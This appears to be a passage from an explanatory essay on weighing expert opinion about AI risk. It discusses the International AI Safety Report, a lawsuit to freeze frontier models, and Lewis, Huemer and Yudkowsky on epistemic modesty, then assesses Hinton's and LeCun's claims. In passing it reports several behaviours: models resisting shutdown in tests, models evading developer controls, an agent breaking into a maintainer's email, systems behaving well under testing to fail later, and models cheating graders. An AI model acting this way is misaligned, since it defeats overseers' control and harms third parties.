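Their argument is still a good reason not to halt development just because a famous scientist gave a figure of 10%. It barely weakens the case for testing, which is worthwhile at any credence above 0.5% in the example and would probably also catch ordinary faults. They also make an exception for forecasts of AI milestones, because people can score those. They warn that the milestone must be meaningful, since one popular forecasting question defined human-level machine intelligence largely by exam performance.

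### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can also ask a large group of experts to describe the evidence without recommending policies. World leaders began a series of such reports after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition, published in February 2026. Bengio chaired a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed in all.

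Outside specialists review early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers consider all the comments but have full discretion over the text, which gives them more independence than Lighthill had. A government or company can object to a sentence but cannot veto it.

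The report's contributors disagree with one another about AI. They include Hinton, Russell and Narayanan as senior advisers and Kapoor as one of the writers. They don't have to agree on a policy, and under its disclaimer the report doesn't necessarily represent any contributor's views. Where the evidence doesn't settle a question, the report can describe several possibilities, such as AI progress slowing down, continuing at its present pace or speeding up dramatically by 2030. The 2026 edition also uses scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

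The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is less severe for measures that a government can easily reverse.

The report's drafting procedure is a good way to find out what a wide range of experts will accept as a fair description of the evidence. But a reader can't tell from the compromise wording how many of them would have preferred a stronger or weaker statement. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The February edition said AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, and by May METR had measured a figure of about three hours for one model.

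In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio, the report's chair, speaking for himself, said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people "can't be in total denial" about them. A policymaker should treat this as the judgment of an eminent scientist who has long warned about catastrophe, not as the finding of more than 100 experts.

### Warnings as evidence in court

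In November 2026 four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, along with the companies' statements that their technology could someday destroy humanity. It says no other industry is allowed to treat developing products that "could kill us all" as inevitable.

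The plaintiffs claim that several practices are unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, as of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no company had filed a response.

A chief executive's warning is good evidence that the company knew about a possible danger. It is much weaker evidence of how likely the danger is, because the executive has no more experience of superintelligent systems than anyone else. American courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it, but that doesn't make the statements true. To show that catastrophe is likely, the plaintiffs would probably need expert witnesses, and California judges can exclude expert opinions based on speculation.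 A scientist who testified to a 10% chance of extinction would have to explain where the figure came from, while one who testified about how often current models evade their developers' controls could point to experiments.

If a court holds executives' warnings against their companies, later warnings could also become less informative. The companies' lawyers would tell executives to say less, and policymakers would find it harder to learn what the people closest to the technology believe.

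## How newcomers can form a view

A student, a journalist or someone thinking of changing careers can't commission tests of experts or call witnesses, as a government can, but may have a few months to read the arguments about alignment. Some writers think this reading should make almost no difference to what the newcomer ends up believing.

### The case for modesty

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, defends the strongest version of this position. He holds that your own conviction should count no more than that of one other person equally well placed to judge, and much less than an expert's.

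Lewis begins with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%. Over thousands of trees, averaging would produce smaller errors than siding with either of them. Lewis concludes that Adam should say 60% too, because the right answer doesn't depend on who holds the evidence. Adam can't object that this ignores what he noticed about the leaves, because his 80% already accounts for them and he would be counting them twice.

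Averaging people's estimates can fail when they have seen different evidence, as Lewis admits in a footnote. He borrows an example from the software developer Hal Finney, in which two people each see a different one of two hidden coins. Both coins are heads, so each person reports a 50% chance that both are. The average is 50%, but the right answer is 100%, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%. A newcomer who collects only experts' percentages can miss a conclusion that they could have worked out from the experts' reasons.

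Lewis also argues that experts are to amateurs as an atomic clock is to a sundial, which adds nothing once you have the clock's reading. In alignment, however, nobody has been able to check the experts' judgments against anything. But Lewis asks people who dismiss experts, "How are you better?" If economists forecast badly or have political biases, it doesn't follow that an amateur forecasts well or has no biases. This is his hardest point to answer. A newcomer who distrusts alignment specialists because they are self-selected pessimists may have picked up that opinion from the first article they read.

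Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three policies: believing what most experts believe, giving up on the question, and weighing the arguments yourself. If the experts agree, weighing the arguments will lead you either to their answer, which you could have had without the work, or away from it, in which case you are probably wrong. If they disagree, people with more time and knowledge have failed to settle the question, and you should expect to fail too. Huemer asks professors to imagine a sincere undergraduate who has studied a difficult ethical question and reached a conclusion. Few would adopt the conclusion just because the student had reached it. If the student's thinking isn't reliable enough for a professor to trust, it is unclear why the student should trust it.

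In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya replies that critical thinking has a value besides reliability. A more practical reply is that someone who knows the argument that RLHF will fail on very capable systems can tell whether a new incident supports that belief, while someone who has merely copied the belief can't, even if both are equally confident.

Modesty may also be self-defeating. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject views as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently reject them too. Lewis proposes being modest about everything except modesty, and concedes that this exception is inelegant. Huemer says he is addressing professional philosophers, who would have to judge his argument on its merits before anyone could defer to them about it. Neither answer is absurd, but both men made an exception for a question they had thought hard about,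 and newcomers will want to do the same.

### The case against modesty

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that trust in experts should depend on what happens to them when they are wrong. He wouldn't second-guess the price of Microsoft shares, because thousands of well-paid people compete to correct any mistake in it and soon find out whether they were right. But the governors of the Bank of Japan earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could make money by fixing its policy. He therefore found it quite believable that the bank was creating too little money, as several economists were saying on their blogs. Less than a month after a friend challenged him about this, the bank set out to double the money supply, and the economy then grew by 2.3%.

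Yudkowsky calls the example cherry-picked, and growth can have other causes. He also had Nobel laureates on his side. Lewis responds to stories like this by saying that people should count the failures too. In his experience, contrarians were right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than right. Yudkowsky reports some of his own failures, including a lost bet that AI would improve more slowly than it did, and Garfinkel's review added larger ones.

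By Yudkowsky's test, expert opinion about alignment is more like the Bank of Japan's policy than a share price, because no market rewards people for being right about superintelligent systems and nobody will find out within months who was right. That is a reason to trust the experts less, but it doesn't justify newcomers in trusting their own judgment more, since they get no feedback either.

Yudkowsky also objects that modesty makes people ignore what they know about themselves. Most people who are dreaming think they are awake, but you needn't take seriously the possibility that you are asleep now, because you have much more evidence than the fact that you think you are awake. In the same way, someone with a long record of accurate forecasts needn't reason like an average person who merely feels they are good at forecasting. A modest person can accept this, since a measured record is the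 kind of evidence they respect, but few newcomers have one.

In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of the book, Yudkowsky says it takes far less work to pick the right expert in an existing dispute than to become one. He compares this to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race instead of winning it yourself. He thinks most people can expect to improve on the world's knowledge of a subject at most twice in their lives, after years of work, but can take sides between experts much more often.

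Even Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of epistemic modesty, doesn't encourage newcomers to invent their own theories of alignment. He and Lewis disagree about whether a newcomer may side with Christiano or LeCun. Choosing between experts is harder than picking the likely winner of a race, because runners have past times to compare. Yudkowsky chose which economists to trust partly by watching whose short-term predictions came true. A newcomer can do the same for claims about the next generation of models, but not yet for claims about systems far beyond it.

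### When the eminent disagree

Huemer advises suspending judgment when a field is divided, and Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer. This advice is useful to someone who has read two books and is 99% sure of catastrophe, or 99% sure that there is nothing to worry about. It is less useful to someone who needs a probability estimate, because they must first decide who the experts are.

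Lewis discusses a case from the early 1940s, when most explosives experts would probably have said that nobody would soon build a vastly more powerful explosive, but the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. Newcomers face a similar choice with the 2022 tournament, where the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' median. They have to judge which group to defer to, and modesty was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

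Lewis admits that in the worst cases modesty offers only a "counsel of despair". But he also suggests a compromise: working out for yourself how the parts of a question fit together, and taking the figures for each part from people who know about it. His example is astronomers who thought space travel infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists on the acceleration a rocket would need, but knew little about whether anyone could produce it. A newcomer to alignment can do the same with a chain of claims like Carlsmith's. The resulting estimate will still be rough, but the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun will affect only some of the claims.

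### Keeping two credences

Lewis distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights", which comes from the arguments alone, from their credence "all things considered", which also reflects what other people think. MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, recommends tracking both and always saying which one you are reporting. Your credence by your own lights can reflect Hinton's reasons, but not the fact that he finds them convincing. A newcomer might say, "From the arguments I'd put the risk at 10%, but so many specialists are worried that my overall figure is 30%."

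Lewis uses Adam and Beatrice to show what goes wrong when people report only overall views. Adam says 80% and never revises it. Beatrice's own impression is 40%, so she averages the two and reports 60%. Then Charlie arrives, looks at the tree and also thinks 40%. He averages his impression with the two figures he has heard:

(80% + 60% + 40%) ÷ 3 = 60%

The average of the three impressions is only 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's opinion once directly and again as part of Beatrice's.

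The error gets worse as more people join. Suppose seven more arrive, each with an impression of 40%, and each averages it with every figure reported so far. All seven will report 60%, because Adam's opinion makes up half of every new figure no matter how many people have spoken.

Average of the ten impressions: (80% + 9 × 40%) ÷ 10 = 44%

Average of the ten reports: (80% + 9 × 60%) ÷ 10 = 62%

A journalist who surveyed the group would find that all ten people think the tree is probably an oak, even though nine of them would think it probably isn't if they judged by the tree alone.

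In a comment on Lewis's essay, a reader describes simulations of a similar problem, in which people take turns guessing a cow's weight and each mixes their own estimate with the crowd's average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the average approaches the true weight. Suppose the first person guesses unaided and the errors in people's own estimates are independent. If everyone else gives the crowd's average and their own estimate equal influence, the average of 100 guesses is about as accurate as the average of 42 independent ones. If the crowd's average has 90% of the influence, that falls to about two. Each person still guesses better than they would alone, so nobody has a selfish reason to stop deferring. *Dangers of deference* adds that the problem gets worse when people choose whom to follow by how many followers that person already has.

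A weak opinion can be useful to a group even if its owner shouldn't trust it. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a hypothetical team of five who vote on the answers to logic problems. The star player is right 90% of the time and the others 75%, and their errors are independent. If everyone copies the star, the team is right 90% of the time. If they all vote for their own answers, the majority is right about 93% of the time. A weaker player who has seen the star's answer should therefore believe it but still vote for her own. But if the star were right 99% of the time and the others 60%, the majority would be right only about 82% of the time, and they should all copy the star.

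Journalists can ask scientists how much of an estimate comes from their own reading of the arguments and how much from trust in other experts. A physicist who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe might say that they would give 2% from the arguments alone and that the rest comes from trusting Hinton. An article that quoted both the physicist and Hinton without asking this would present Hinton's opinion twice.

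Commenters on MichaelA's post point out that the two credences are hard to keep apart for long. It probably helps to write down and date your own impression before looking up what anyone famous thinks.

### Deferring on what to believe, study and do

A newcomer can accept someone's reading list without accepting their conclusions. Specialists usually know which papers matter and which objections already have answers, and a bad reading list wastes only a few weeks. A newcomer who finds LeCun persuasive should therefore let an alignment specialist choose some of their reading, and one who finds Hinton persuasive should ask a sceptic to do the same.

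Choosing a research topic is different, because the choice affects what the whole field learns. Suppose 100 researchers defer to one another and agree that approach A is 60% likely to be the best and approach B 40%. If each works on the approach that seems most promising, all 100 will work on A. One of MichaelA's readers argues that people should follow their own impressions when choosing a topic, so that the field's work reflects the range of its members' views. MichaelA answers that skills matter too, and that someone well suited to B may do more good working on it even if she thinks A is more important.

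Decisions that affect other people call for more deference. Yudkowsky sided with the economist Scott Sumner against the Bank of Japan, but Sumner is more modest than Yudkowsky. In a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner says he looks for the truth independently of the consensus, but that if he were made dictator he should carry out the consensus policy instead of his own. Similarly, a student could spend years on an unpopular theory of alignment and still not want a government to rely on it.

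People also defer to authority without changing their beliefs. A new employee at an AI company should normally follow its security rules even before being convinced that every rule is wise. But after a year of acting as if the company's approach to safety is sound, the employee may come to believe that it is without having examined it.

There is less reason to defer to experts when a decision depends on values. *Deference Culture in EA* gives the example of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. It makes sense to rely on GiveWell's research into which charities save the most lives, but less sense to rely on how it weighs saving lives against raising incomes, a judgment GiveWell itself is far less confident in. Similarly, someone deciding whether to take a job at an AI company can rely on a specialist's estimate of the risk, but has to decide for themselves how much risk to other people a good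 salary and interesting work can justify.

### What a non-specialist can check

*Tools for deferring gracefully* points out that investigating a belief properly is hard work, so people have to choose what to investigate. Some things are easy to check. Anyone can find the full interview behind a headline, see whether a forecast with a deadline came true, or multiply the probabilities in a p(doom) estimate. Russell's argument about the coffee robot can be followed with two lines of algebra. A careful reader of Severin Field's survey could notice that its abstract and results differ on how many people had heard of instrumental convergence.

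People who know some statistics can check more. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* argues that knowing statistics, experimental design and a little background is enough to interpret some medical research and most social science, though its writer admits that this may be overconfident. The same skills would help with surveys of AI researchers, whose results depend heavily on how the questions were worded and who replied.

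Experiments on AI models are harder for newcomers to judge. A newcomer who read that misaligned models recover after training on a few good examples would have had no reason to suspect that the recovery depended largely on the length of the responses. Newcomers also can't see companies' unpublished tests, and they can rarely tell whether a tool for detecting deception works or has only passed easy trials. Even specialists can't yet check whether a method will work on systems far more capable than people.

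Newcomers should be most careful when they find a short argument that seems to settle everything. Lewis describes students who learn in an introductory economics course why a minimum wage must hurt the workers it is meant to help. Economists know that argument, and many support a minimum wage anyway, so they probably know something else that the students don't. Likewise, a newcomer who decides that alignment is easy because people can always pull the plug, or impossible because of Rice's theorem, is probably missing something that experts know. Lewis passes on a good way to test such an argument. Its author and a sceptic hire an expert to read it. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert's opinion moves substantially towards the author's, and the author pays if it doesn't.

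### Reading a statement by Hinton

In Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things", and called this the central difficulty. Taken literally, the quotation means that a system can be very intelligent without wanting what people want. It doesn't cover how often this will happen or whether people can prevent it. One clear case would prove him right, and the agent that Christiano described at the same event comes close. Field adds that the agent broke into the code maintainer's email, which took skill and was not what anyone wanted. Calling the problem "central" is a bigger claim, because it ranks this difficulty above others, such as competition between companies.

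Hinton also made an argument about training systems to give answers people like, which newcomers can follow without trusting his instincts. That argument is well within his expertise, but ranking the difficulties is less so because it also requires knowledge of companies and governments.

His record is excellent on what neural networks can learn but poor on how soon they would replace radiologists. According to Field, he told the audience that throughout his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He deserves credit for giving up such a comfortable belief about his life's work. But he held it for decades, which is a reason not to treat his present view as the product of a lifetime's thought about the danger.

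Christiano's agreement adds little, because the organisers of lectures named after Hinton were unlikely to pair Hinton with someone who thought there was no problem. Wiener's adds more, because he drew much the same distinction in 1960, long before anyone had trained a language model. LeCun provides the most useful support, because his proposal to hard-wire good objectives into machines would be unnecessary if intelligent machines had good objectives anyway.

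Experiments are unlikely to change Hinton's mind about the distinction itself, but they might change his view of its importance if they showed each generation of models cheating less than the one before, even on tasks where no grader could catch them. Field doesn't report what evidence he would accept, and an interviewer should ask him.

### The same questions for LeCun

LeCun predicts that engineers will make advanced AI safe as they develop it, as they did with jet engines. This is a much larger claim than Hinton's. It is true only if engineers succeed with every generation of systems that could do serious harm, and companies give them the time to do it.

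LeCun's ridicule of people's fears mostly expresses a feeling, but the comparison with jet engines is an argument, and newcomers can judge for themselves how similar the cases are. One difference is that an AI system might behave well during tests in order to fail later, which a faulty engine doesn't do. LeCun's expertise covers how people might build and modify an AI system, but not whether companies will wait until it is safe.

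Like Hinton, Yann LeCun was right about neural networks when few people agreed. His 2019 prediction that AI would not have a survival instinct looks weaker now that some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, though researchers dispute what this means.

LeCun does better on independent agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor, and Belrose and Pope, have seen much the same models as he has, but they give different reasons for optimism, so their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had repeated his argument about jet engines.

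It is hard to say what would change LeCun's mind. His prediction has no deadline, so he could count any accident short of a catastrophe as part of the process of making AI safe. If a language model did something terrible, he could say he always thought language models were the wrong design. An interviewer could ask him what result from his own company's systems would count against his prediction.

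Hinton's statement holds up better under these questions, mainly because he claims so much less, but that also makes it weak evidence about how hard alignment is. If even LeCun can accept it, scientists would probably say it about as often whether alignment is easy or very hard. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so a newcomer who thought there was a 30% chance that alignment is very hard should still think so after hearing it. LeCun's prediction would lower that figure a great deal if the newcomer could rely on it, but the comparison with jet engines assumes that engineers will get a second chance, which Hinton doubts.
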